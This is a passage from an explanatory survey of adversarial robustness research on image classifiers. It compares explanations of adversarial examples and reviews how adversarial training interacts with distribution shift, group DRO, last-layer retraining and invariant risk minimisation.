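Nobody knows exactly where the manifold of real photos lies, so Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, made a dataset whose manifold is known. The dataset, Squiggles, contains drawings of curves, and the task is to tell whether a curve crosses itself. A program draws each picture from a list of numbers. Changing these numbers always gives another valid drawing, and the program can work out its correct label. A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million drawings, with none repeated, reached 98.75% accuracy on new ones.

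An ordinary pixel attack that was hard for people to see cut accuracy to 12.86%. When the attacker could change only the numbers used to generate the drawing, accuracy stayed at 94.8% even at the most damaging attack size, with over 90% fewer errors than under the pixel attack. Most of the remaining errors were on drawings that people also find ambiguous.

The errors were also closer than usual to the true boundary between the classes, though not as close as the network's ordinary test errors. Kindermans and Staats found that 53% of those ordinary errors were within the smallest distance they measured, compared with 6% of all drawings. Pixel attacks, by contrast, worked on easy drawings as well as hard ones.

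They then widened the manifold by adding random noise to the training drawings, which put the attacked drawings well inside the region covered by the training data. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. This second result is weaker evidence for the manifold account, because the error-set argument also predicts that a network with fewer errors on noisy inputs will have more distant adversarial examples.

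The main difficulty is extending this to photographs. Noise training protected Squiggles far better than it protects CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. It also worked less well on larger drawings, with 88.5% accuracy at 120 by 120 pixels instead of 60 by 60, under an equally strong attack per pixel. Defences that move an image back onto a learned manifold have failed against attackers who knew about them, perhaps because the learned manifold was too inaccurate. Earlier studies also found adversarial examples on the manifold in other artificial datasets, so an image can be adversarial without leaving the manifold.

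A newer geometric account explains adversarial examples by how much of the input space a network assigns to each class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random static and changed it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed a cat, for example. They then estimated how many independent directions a large set of such images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photos of a class varied in only 10 to 20. If the "cat" region fills nearly the whole space, every photo of a dog is close to it.

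Across 18 networks, lower-dimensional regions went with higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust network's regions had about 250 dimensions. Some of this relationship may come from the method, because if a network is easy to fool, the search barely has to change the static, so the collected images still vary in almost every direction.

The manifold account suggests that networks are unprepared for any shift that introduces unfamiliar kinds of image, but that most such shifts do much less damage than an attack. In the cow-and-camel example, a random change in the unused directions would typically need a length of about 20 to cancel the score, compared with 0.37 for an attack. Squiggles shows the difference in practice. Kindermans and Staats used two programs that drew noticeably different curves. A network trained on one program's curves scored 98.72% on the other's, almost the same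 as on the first program's, yet nearly any small pixel attack could fool it.

### Superposition

The third account concerns how the network represents features internally. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, and a feature such as "has wheels" corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A layer of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If the network stores more features than that, some directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up a little of the others. This arrangement is called superposition, and the unwanted contribution is called interference.

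Superposition works well when few features are present at once. Suppose "camel" overlaps by 0.1 with each of fifty other features, and the network ignores any camel signal below 0.5. A normal photo of a cow contains two of the fifty at full strength, which adds only 0.2 to the camel signal. If an attacker instead adds all fifty at a strength of 0.12, together they contribute 0.6, and the network detects a camel.

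Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to recover them. These networks store more features when each feature is rarer in the data. Networks that stored more features per dimension were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack. Making the networks more robust through adversarial training also reduced the number of features they stored per dimension.

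Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly in ResNet18s trained on ImageNet. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few learned features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for more robust networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. PGD attacks also activated 2.8 times as many of these features in the last stage as clean images did. However, Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a ResNet18 to see whether its robustness changed.

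Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further by predicting what attacks should look like. In their toy task, a matrix $W$ compresses the input, and the network reads off each class along its own direction. To turn class $a$ into class $b$, the best small $\ell_2$ attack is

$$\delta\;\propto\;W^{\top}(w_b-w_a)$$

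where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the directions for the two classes. The attack therefore also changes evidence for unrelated classes whose directions overlap with these. Attacks found by PGD matched the prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When the training data led separate networks to arrange their features in the same way, 98% of attacks carried over from one to another. With unconstrained arrangements, only 5% did. When the layer had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

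The results for image networks are less clear. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers. When this layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted the pattern of the attacks well (correlation 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that adversarial robustness stayed low throughout, even though ten dimensions gave the classes more room. Earlier layers may still have been crowded, so this doesn't refute the account, but it is the best reason to doubt that interference between classes is the main cause.

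Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects superposition to non-robust features. He used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis but made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 faint. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels of rarity he tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 at two of these levels. On this view, adversarial training reduces superposition because it discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. However, the experiment made the faint features easy to discard. They were 30 times weaker than the strong ones, so each contributed about 900 times less to the squared error, and dropping them barely increased it. In photographs, by contrast, non-robust features can add many percentage points of accuracy.

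So far, the causal evidence comes from toy networks. The ResNet18 evidence depends on sparse autoencoders, whose accuracy could improve for other reasons. Shi and colleagues also cite a study by Bereska and colleagues in which the number of features, counted a different way, sometimes rose with robustness. Language models probably store far more features than they have dimensions, but none of these experiments attacked a language model.

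Superposition has no clear implication for natural shifts. A new hospital or country could bring together features that rarely occurred together in training, which would increase interference. But accidental interference partly cancels out. If the fifty traces in the camel example had random signs, they would typically add up to less than 0.1, not 0.6. In the vision transformers, accuracy on corrupted images followed clean accuracy, and Shi and colleagues found no general result linking superposition to performance on shifted data.

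### Telling the accounts apart

The three accounts are compatible if none has to explain every adversarial example. A faint but predictive pattern in the data can also take up space in a crowded layer. As Stevinson and colleagues note, attacks that exploit the crowding will usually leave the manifold, because real images don't activate features in those combinations.

Non-robust features and the manifold account are harder to combine, because changes that lead away from real images would not be expected to teach a network to recognise real images. Nakkiran suggests that an ordinary attack moves the image a little towards real members of the target class and also moves it in arbitrary directions off the manifold. He designed his own attack to keep only the second effect.

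Repeating the relabelling experiment on Squiggles would test this. If a network trained only on attacked, relabelled drawings classified clean ones correctly, the attacks would have to contain useful features even though they leave the manifold. If it learned only the wrong labels, explaining the attacks on Squiggles would not require non-robust features.

To test whether superposition or non-robust features are the main cause of adversarial examples, researchers would have to reduce superposition in every layer of a realistic network without changing the data or losing accuracy. The network should become much harder to attack if superposition is the main cause. If non-robust features are, it should stay vulnerable however far superposition is reduced, because relying on faint patterns in the data would still be the best way to lower the training loss.

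Some fragility may have none of these causes. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. Brightness alone separates the two classes, and a small change can almost never flip it, so the task has no non-robust features and no shortage of space. Yet after the network had fitted almost all of its 10,000 training images, changing each pixel by a tenth of the noise range fooled it on nearly every test image. Most changed pixels would still be within the range seen in training, so the attack hardly leaves the manifold either. The network had bent its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels, and stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier.

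## Whether robustness to attack and robustness to shift go together

A network trained to resist attacks might also perform better on data from a new hospital or camera. The explanations of adversarial examples don't settle whether it will, but there is a proof that resisting attacks helps when the shift is very small.

### The shifts that adversarial training covers

Suppose each photo in $P$ can move by up to $\varepsilon$, measured in the attacker's norm, while its label stays the same. Different movements produce different distributions. Write $\mathcal{U}_\varepsilon$ for the set of all of them. Then

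$$R_{P,\varepsilon}(f)=\max_{Q\in\,\mathcal{U}_\varepsilon}R_Q(f)$$

so the loss under attack equals the ordinary loss on the worst of these nearby distributions. The proof has two steps. In any of these distributions, each photo has moved to a place the attacker could have chosen, so its loss can't exceed the attacker's maximum. And if every photo moves to the attacker's choice, the loss on the resulting distribution equals that maximum.

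Mathematicians describe $\mathcal{U}_\varepsilon$ using the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the farthest any example moves when one distribution is turned into another with the longest move kept as short as possible. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves the equality for this distance. *Adversarial flows* (2024) adds the condition on labels by making the distance infinite if any label changes. A network with a true robust accuracy of 70% at 8/255 therefore has at least 70% accuracy on every shifted distribution in which no brightness value changes by more than about 3%.

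*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) shows that the same fact offers some protection against tampering with the training data. If someone alters each training photo by up to $\varepsilon$, each original is within $\varepsilon$ of its altered version, so the loss under attack on the altered photos is an upper limit on the ordinary loss on the originals. Adversarial training lowers this limit even if no one knows what was altered.

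Most natural shifts are too large for the guarantee. A scanner that brightens every pixel value by 10% of the range changes each one by more than three times the usual limit, and moving a camera sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by far more. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* argues that limits of this kind can't capture a wide range of natural variation. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about changed backgrounds.

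The guarantee also concerns $P$ itself, while training uses only a sample from it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, studied a form of training that limits the average movement, so that a few photos can move far if the rest stay put. It still led to robust overfitting, because it makes no allowance for the difference between the sample and $P$. They added a second budget, $\gamma$, for that difference. With $n$ training examples, the new training loss is an upper limit on the true loss with probability at least

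$$1-e^{-\gamma n}\left(\frac{4}{\delta}\right)^{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover all possible inputs. (The radius depends on the first budget.) This formula covers both a small sample and an attack, and in experiments the method reduced robust overfitting. As a guarantee it is very weak, because $m$ is enormous. Liu and colleagues point out that CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 26 independent ways. But dividing a 26-dimensional cube into cells a tenth as wide already takes $10^{26}$ cells, and the formula promises nothing unless $\gamma n$ is larger than $m$.

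### What large comparisons of networks show

Beyond these small shifts, the question is empirical. Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned over 31,000 networks, tested them on natural shifts, and looked for an answer with factor analysis. This is a method for finding a few hidden quantities that explain why many measurements rise and fall together. School marks in algebra and geometry, for instance, may both reflect a general ability in mathematics.

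They used six measurements of each network. Two were its error rate and its log-likelihood, which rewards confidence in the right answer. Two more were its error rates under a weaker and a stronger $\ell_2$ attack. The fifth was calibration error, which is low if the network is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The last was how unequally it treated different groups of images. They took all six on ID and OOD data, and all except the attack errors on synthetically corrupted ID data. Four unrelated factors accounted for most of the pattern:

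- The first covered ordinary error, log-likelihood and error under attack, on clean and corrupted data. It also contributed strongly to OOD error.
- The second appeared in nearly every OOD measurement and almost nowhere else.
- The third was mainly calibration.
- The fourth was mainly unequal treatment of groups.

Error under attack on ID data hardly depended on the second factor. It should have if resisting attacks required some skill, beyond ordinary accuracy, that also helps with natural shifts. Wenzel and colleagues also predicted each network's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy, and error under attack explained almost none of what the prediction missed. However, error under attack did closely follow error on synthetic corruptions.

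However, their fine-tuning did not include adversarial training, so the study compares networks whose robustness differs for incidental reasons. It can't show what happens when someone deliberately raises robustness.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 image models, including adversarially trained ones, on nine qualities. Three of these were robustness to attacks, to corruptions, and to unfamiliar renditions such as sketches and silhouettes. Robustness to attacks had no statistically significant correlation with either of the other two kinds of robustness.

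Hesse and colleagues' result is compatible with the close link that Wenzel and colleagues found between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions. Hesse and colleagues divide each robustness score by the model's clean accuracy, which removes much of the variation the scores would otherwise share.

They also compared matched groups of models that differed in how they were trained. The last three columns of the table give the share of clean accuracy that the models kept.

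| Change from ordinary training | Clean accuracy | Kept under attack | Kept on corrupted images | Kept on unfamiliar renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82% → 74% | 12% → 52% | 66% → 62% | 60% → 63% |
| A modern recipe with 600 passes through the data | 79% → 80% | 12% → 47% | 50% → 6% | 52% → 31% |
| Training on images with text, as for CLIP | 81% → 74% | 18% → 10% | 62% → 60% | 56% → 100% |
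| Pretraining without labels, then fine-tuning | 81% → 84% | 16% → 24% | 67% → 73% | 58% → 73% |

Hesse and colleagues list better performance on unfamiliar renditions as a benefit of adversarial training, but the rise from 60% to 63% of clean accuracy is not statistically significant. Clean accuracy itself fell, so accuracy on these images dropped from roughly 49% to 47%.

The second and third rows are the clearest evidence that the two kinds of robustness don't always change together. The long recipe made models much harder to attack but nearly useless on corrupted images. Hesse and colleagues suggest that it moves the decision boundary away from the training images while fitting the training distribution too closely. Some of the gain under attack could be an artefact, because both of their attacks follow the gradient and a network can resist such attacks without being robust. However,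 they report very similar conclusions with AutoAttack. Training with text made models less resistant to attacks but didn't reduce their accuracy on unfamiliar renditions. Pretraining without labels helped with everything, so it is possible to improve both kinds of robustness at once.

### When adversarial training favours spurious features

Adversarial training can even make some shifts more harmful. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain why with a linear model that predicts a number. The true answer depends only on core features, but spurious features are correlated with them. If the model has weights $\theta$ and an ordinary squared error of $s^2$, its expected squared error under attack is

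$$s^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;s\,\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

The attack adds the last two terms, and both grow with the size of the weights, $\|\theta\|_q$. The norm used to measure this size depends on the attacker's limit. Suppose a core feature and a spurious one are almost always equal in the training data, so any weights that add up to 1 predict about equally well. The table compares a model that uses only the core feature with one that uses both.

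| What the attack limits | What counts as the size of the weights | Core only (1 and 0) | Split (½ and ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$: the sum of all changes | the largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_2$: the length of the whole change | the length of the weights | 1 | 0.71 |
| $\ell_\infty$: the largest single change | the sum of the weights | 1 | 1 |

Under an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ limit, the attacker must divide the budget if the model uses both features, so adversarial training pushes the model towards the spurious feature. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker can change both features by the full amount, so splitting the weight between them does not reduce the damage. But if the spurious feature takes values three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on that feature alone gives the same predictions and cuts the damage to a third. Adversarial training then favours the spurious feature under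 an $\ell_\infty$ limit too.

Photos have large spurious features, such as grass, so a network trained to withstand small changes may rely more on the background than on an animal's coat.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained with $\ell_2$ attacks and ten with $\ell_\infty$ attacks, for reliance on image backgrounds. In one test, they pasted objects onto new backgrounds, taken first from images of the object's own class and then from images of random classes. The drop in accuracy from the first to the second measures this reliance. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger drop than ordinary networks of the same design. A ResNet-50 trained with the largest $\ell_2$ budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while the ordinary version lost 9.7%. On Waterbirds, all the $\ell_2$ networks and 60% of the $\ell_\infty$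 networks had a larger accuracy gap than ordinary networks between birds on their usual background and birds on an unusual one.

The effect of adversarial training also depended on the kind of shift. Adversarially trained networks kept about the same share of their clean accuracy as ordinary networks on ImageNet-C, whose corruptions affect object and background alike, but a smaller share than ordinary networks on ObjectNet, where the backgrounds and viewpoints are unusual.

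In the reverse experiment, Moayeri and colleagues made a spurious feature more useful and measured robustness to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red for five of the classes and slightly green for the other five, with exceptions. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate ordinary networks were under attack, as long as the test images were tinted the same way. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on clean images. So a spurious feature can make a network harder to attack, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples simply result from spurious features.

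The effect of adversarial training on reliance on backgrounds isn't always large. In a similar test with changed backgrounds, Hesse and colleagues found that their measure of focus on the object fell only from 94% to 93% with adversarial training, a difference that could be due to chance. The theory also treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input, whereas in photos they are often mixed together.

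Attacks can also target backgrounds. Xin and colleagues add the same perturbation to all the photos from one source, so it can exploit only what those photos have in common, such as a grassy background. Networks trained with these perturbations on images whose backgrounds matched the class were 72.6% accurate on random backgrounds, slightly better than the 71.9% from ordinary training.

### When it reduces reliance on them

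Adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ limit can also make a network less dependent on a spurious feature. Wang and colleagues worked out when this happens, using the model of noisy features described earlier. They measure how easily a feature separates the two classes by its separability $m$, which for a single number is the square of the distance from zero to the class centre, in standard deviations of the noise. If $m_1$ belongs to the core feature, $m_2$ to the spurious one, and $\tau$ is the relative weight on the spurious feature, a linear classifier has an accuracy of

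$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1\pm\tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2m_2}}\right)$$

The plus sign applies to the majority group, where the spurious feature matches the label, and the minus sign to the minority group, where it doesn't. Here are the results for the earlier example in which the spurious feature is easier to detect ($m_1=1$ and $m_2=4$), with different weights on that feature. The last two columns are averages over training data with 95% of examples in the majority group, and over balanced test data.

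| Weight on the spurious feature, $\tau$ | Majority group | Minority group | Training distribution | Balanced test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 9.0% | 94.2% | 53.9% |
| 0.2 | 95.3% | 57.4% | 93.4% | 76.4% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.2 reduces accuracy by less than a percentage point on the training distribution and raises it by more than 22 points on balanced data. So even a small change from adversarial training, in either direction, could greatly affect accuracy after a shift.

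Wang and colleagues simplified adversarial training to two stages. They fitted a classifier to clean data, used it to attack the training data once, and then fitted a second classifier to the attacked data. Attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit made the second classifier less dependent on the spurious feature when that feature matched the label only moderately often, for a broad range of separabilities, or when it nearly always matched the label but the core feature was easier to detect. When the spurious feature nearly always matched the label and was the easier one to detect, both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks could increase this dependence.

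A rough calculation with averages shows why. Suppose the core feature is centred on 1 in the direction of the label. The spurious feature is centred on 1.5 and matches the label 75% of the time, so it averages 0.75 in that direction. An attack that moves both features by 0.1 towards the wrong class removes 10% of the core feature's average and 13% of the spurious feature's, which makes the core feature relatively more useful. If the spurious feature matches the label 95% of the time, it averages 1.35 and loses 7%, so the spurious feature becomes relatively more useful.

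Wang and colleagues checked their results on artificial data with two features and saw the same pattern when they used adversarial training with fresh attacks at every step. They didn't test photographs, where separability is hard to measure. Still, in both papers the dangerous case is a spurious feature that is strong and nearly always matches the label. The backgrounds in Waterbirds are probably like this.

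### Bird sounds

Adversarial training helped with a natural shift in a study of bird recordings. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings made by pointing a microphone at one bird, then tested them on recordings from fixed sensors, with wind, other equipment and several species singing at once. The networks received each sound as a spectrogram, an image of how strong each pitch is over time, so the attacks worked as they do on photos.

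The score was mean average precision, which is 1 if the network ranks every recording of a species above every recording without it. Averaged over seven test sites, adversarial training raised the score from 0.38 to 0.41 for a standard convolutional network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for a network that compares sounds with learned examples of each species. On the noisy recordings of one site, the second network improved from 0.25 to 0.32. At the site where ordinary training already scored 0.68, neither network gained more than 0.01.

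The networks tended to gain more at sites whose recordings differed more from the training data. The rank correlation between the gain and the estimated size of the shift was 0.43 for ordinary attacks and 0.75 for attacks on the network's internal representation. With only seven sites, neither correlation reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The study also can't show that the attacks caused the improvement, because the training method perturbed the network's weights as well as its inputs, and the comparison with ordinary training removed both at once. The networks didn't become very robust either. The better network scored 0.15 under an attack a tenth as large as those used in training, on a measure of how much performance it kept, where 1 means no loss.

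The result is compatible with the trade-off on photos. Moayeri and colleagues found extra harm only where a shift broke a spurious correlation, and wind, traffic and different microphones are more like synthetic corruptions than like a misleading background. The bird networks also had much more room to improve than an ImageNet classifier tested on ImageNet.

### Whether robust accuracy survives a shift

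So far, attacks and shifts have mostly appeared separately, but in use an attacker may target a network whose data have already changed. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 networks, nearly all adversarially trained, under both at once. They used 23 dataset shifts, including the 15 standard corruptions, the rebuilt test sets and ObjectNet, and attacked the shifted images with the same kind of attack and perturbation budget as in training.

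They also tested six unfamiliar attacks on unshifted images. Two used a larger budget or a different norm, two limited the visible change to the image as measured by a model of perception, one changed the image's colours, and one warped it slightly. The table gives the average loss of robust accuracy in percentage points.

| Training data and attack | Dataset shifts | Unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|
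| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 27 | 22 |

Some shifts reduced robust accuracy much more than average. On CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ attacks, fog lowered it by 30 points and changes in contrast lowered it by 32. The next table shows robust accuracy for some of the methods.

| Training method (CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$) | Original images | Shifted images | Unfamiliar attacks |
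|---|---|---|---|
| BDM, with synthetic training images | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| AS, which combines two networks | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| HE, with a normalised output layer | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% |
| TRADES | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% |
| FBF, with one-step attacks | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% |

The shifts reduced robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. The leading network (first row) kept about four-fifths of its clean accuracy, which fell from 93.2% on the original images to 76.0% on the shifted ones, but less than two-thirds of its robust accuracy.

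The networks that are most robust on the original images lose the most points of robust accuracy on shifted images, mainly because they start with more. The leading network kept 63% of its robust accuracy on shifted images, and the weakest in the table kept 58%. Li and colleagues instead conclude from the larger point losses that progress on the original images brings diminishing returns.

For most dataset shifts, robust accuracy on shifted images rose linearly with robust accuracy on the original ones ($R^2$ above 0.9). This agrees with Wenzel and colleagues, who found that error under attack transferred from ID to OOD data better than any of their other measures. According to the OODRobustBench website, the trend doesn't follow from the similar one for clean accuracy, since clean and robust accuracy often move in opposite directions. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy on the original images did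 not predict robust accuracy on the shifted ones.

The line fitted less well for noise, fog and contrast changes, and some networks fell far below it. HAT, a method with 60.9% robust accuracy on the original images, lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9 points.

Li and colleagues extended the lines to networks with perfect robust accuracy on the original images. Such networks would average only 66% robust accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 71% under $\ell_2$ attacks, and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. For fog on ImageNet, the line is so shallow that ten more points of robust accuracy on the original images would add only about one point on the foggy ones.

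These ceilings depend on a long extrapolation, since the best CIFAR-10 network in the study was at 71%. They also depend on the scale, because Li and colleagues fitted lines to plain percentages. On the probit scale that Miller and colleagues used for clean accuracy, any rising line reaches 100% on shifted images when it reaches 100% on the original ones. The 43% figure is therefore better read as a sign of how slowly current methods improve under shift than as a limit on what is possible.

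Robustness to unfamiliar attacks was harder to predict. Networks that resisted attacks with one budget or norm usually resisted attacks with others, and also did well against colour changes. But for CIFAR-10 networks trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, robustness to those attacks had almost no correlation with robustness to warping or to one of the perceptual attacks. HE ranked 70th on the attack used in training and third once shifts and unfamiliar attacks were counted.

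Extra training data, real or synthetic, improved robust accuracy both on shifted images and against unfamiliar attacks, and raised it above the trend. Vision transformers exceeded the trend by more than any other design tested. Larger networks did better on shifted images but mostly not against unfamiliar attacks.

Methods designed only for shifts gave no protection against attacks. CARD-Deck, which led a public ranking for accuracy on corrupted images, reached 83.5% on the shifted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 64.6% for a small network with standard adversarial training. Under attack, CARD-Deck's accuracy on the same images was 0.5%, compared with 30.2% for the small network. Li and colleagues also tested a method that tries to achieve both kinds of robustness by training on several kinds of attack and treating each as a separate domain. On the shifted images, it did worse than standard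 adversarial training, with 59.9% accuracy without an attack and 26.2% under attack.

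## Training methods meant to survive shift

The success of methods designed for distribution shift depends largely on what their users know in advance, such as which feature is spurious or which hospital each image came from.

### Training for the worst group

Suppose the makers of the cow-and-camel classifier know that backgrounds may mislead it, and can record the background of every training photo. They can then sort the photos into four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains the network to lower its loss on whichever group is doing worst:

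$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training photos in group $g$. A network with a low expected loss on every group also has a low expected loss on any mixture of them, so its loss stays low if cows on sand become common, but this is not guaranteed for cows in snow.

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$. After an example from group $g$ with loss $\ell$, it multiplies $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then scales the network's update on that example by $q_g$. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 2 and 0.1, with $\eta=0.1$, their weights are 87% and 13% after ten examples from each.

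The table shows accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds test images.

| Training | Ordinary | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, until the network fits the training set | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Group DRO works best when something stops the network from memorising the training set. Once a network fits every training example, its loss is close to zero on every group, so there is no worst group left to improve. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which blond men are rare, group DRO with standard settings and ordinary training both recognised hair colour with 41.1% accuracy in the worst group. With early stopping, group DRO reached 88.3%.

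Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 15.4 points from training to test images in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant and $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. This term is about eight times larger for the smallest group than for the largest, so training gives the smallest group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

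### Retraining only the last layer

Recording the background of every training photo takes a lot of work. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, describe a method that needs this information only for a small validation set. They train a network in the ordinary way, throw away its last layer, and fit a new one on validation data in which every combination of class and background is equally common. The other layers stay fixed, so the retraining takes very little computation.

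| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (whether two sentences contradict) | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

This works because the network has usually learned the core feature already. An ordinarily trained network scored 73.8% on the worst Waterbirds group, but 93.7% when Kirichenko and colleagues put the birds on a plain grey background. A network trained only on images where the background matched the bird went from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds, but their last layers gave the background too much weight.

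The result also qualifies the work of Shah and colleagues on simplicity bias, in which networks shown a digit above a vehicle seemed to ignore the vehicle. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on similar pictures, in which the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time. With a new last layer, these networks could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. Networks trained on pictures in which the digit always matched could not, so a few exceptions in the training data make a large difference.

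A new last layer can only use features that the network already has. The Waterbirds networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped them recognise birds. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves networks susceptible to spurious correlations.

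Later versions seemed to work without any information about groups, even when the held-out data were a random part of the same unbalanced training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, controlled the balance of both the held-out and training sets and found that the new layer clearly helped only when its data were more balanced than the training data. Some of these versions balance the groups indirectly. AFR, for instance, weights each held-out example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct class and $\gamma$ is an adjustable constant. With $\gamma=4$, an example with $p=0.2$ counts about 20 times as much as one with $p=0.95$. Images of cows on sand tend to have a low $p$, so they count for more even if nobody has labelled the backgrounds.

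### Features that work in every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires each training example to be labelled with its source, which Arjovsky and colleagues call an environment, but does not require anyone to identify the spurious feature. In their example, 80% of the cow photos from one country and 90% of those from another show green pasture. Suppose 20% of the camel photos from the first country and 10% from the second also have a green background, and the two animals are equally common. A photo with a green background then shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second, so no single rule based on the background is best in both. The relation between the animal's shape and its label is the same in every environment.

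IRM looks for features $\Phi$ for which one classifier $w$ is the best possible in every environment $e$:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every }e$$

This is too hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead. They multiply the network's output by a number $w$, fixed at 1, and check whether changing $w$ slightly would lower the loss in any environment:

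$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_e\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R_e(w\,\Phi)\big\|^2_{w=1}\Big]$$

In the example, a network that uses only the background and is trained on both countries equally would give "cow" a probability of 0.85 on green. That is too high for the first country and too low for the second. The gradients for $w$ are about 0.087 and −0.087. They cancel out in the average loss, so ordinary training leaves $w$ unchanged, but both of their squares add to the penalty.

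If the two countries were its groups, group DRO would cover mixtures of them, in which 80 to 90% of cows stand on green. IRM is meant to work even where only 10% do.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that invariant risk minimisation (IRM) often fails to exclude features whose relation to the label varies between environments. They analysed a model with $d_e$ such features and others whose relation to the label is constant. If the input is a linear mix of all these features and IRM learns a linear representation $\Phi$, it succeeds when there are more than $d_e$ training environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, its solution relies on the varying features, however many examples each environment has. Photos may have thousands of varying features, while a typical dataset comes from a handful of environments.

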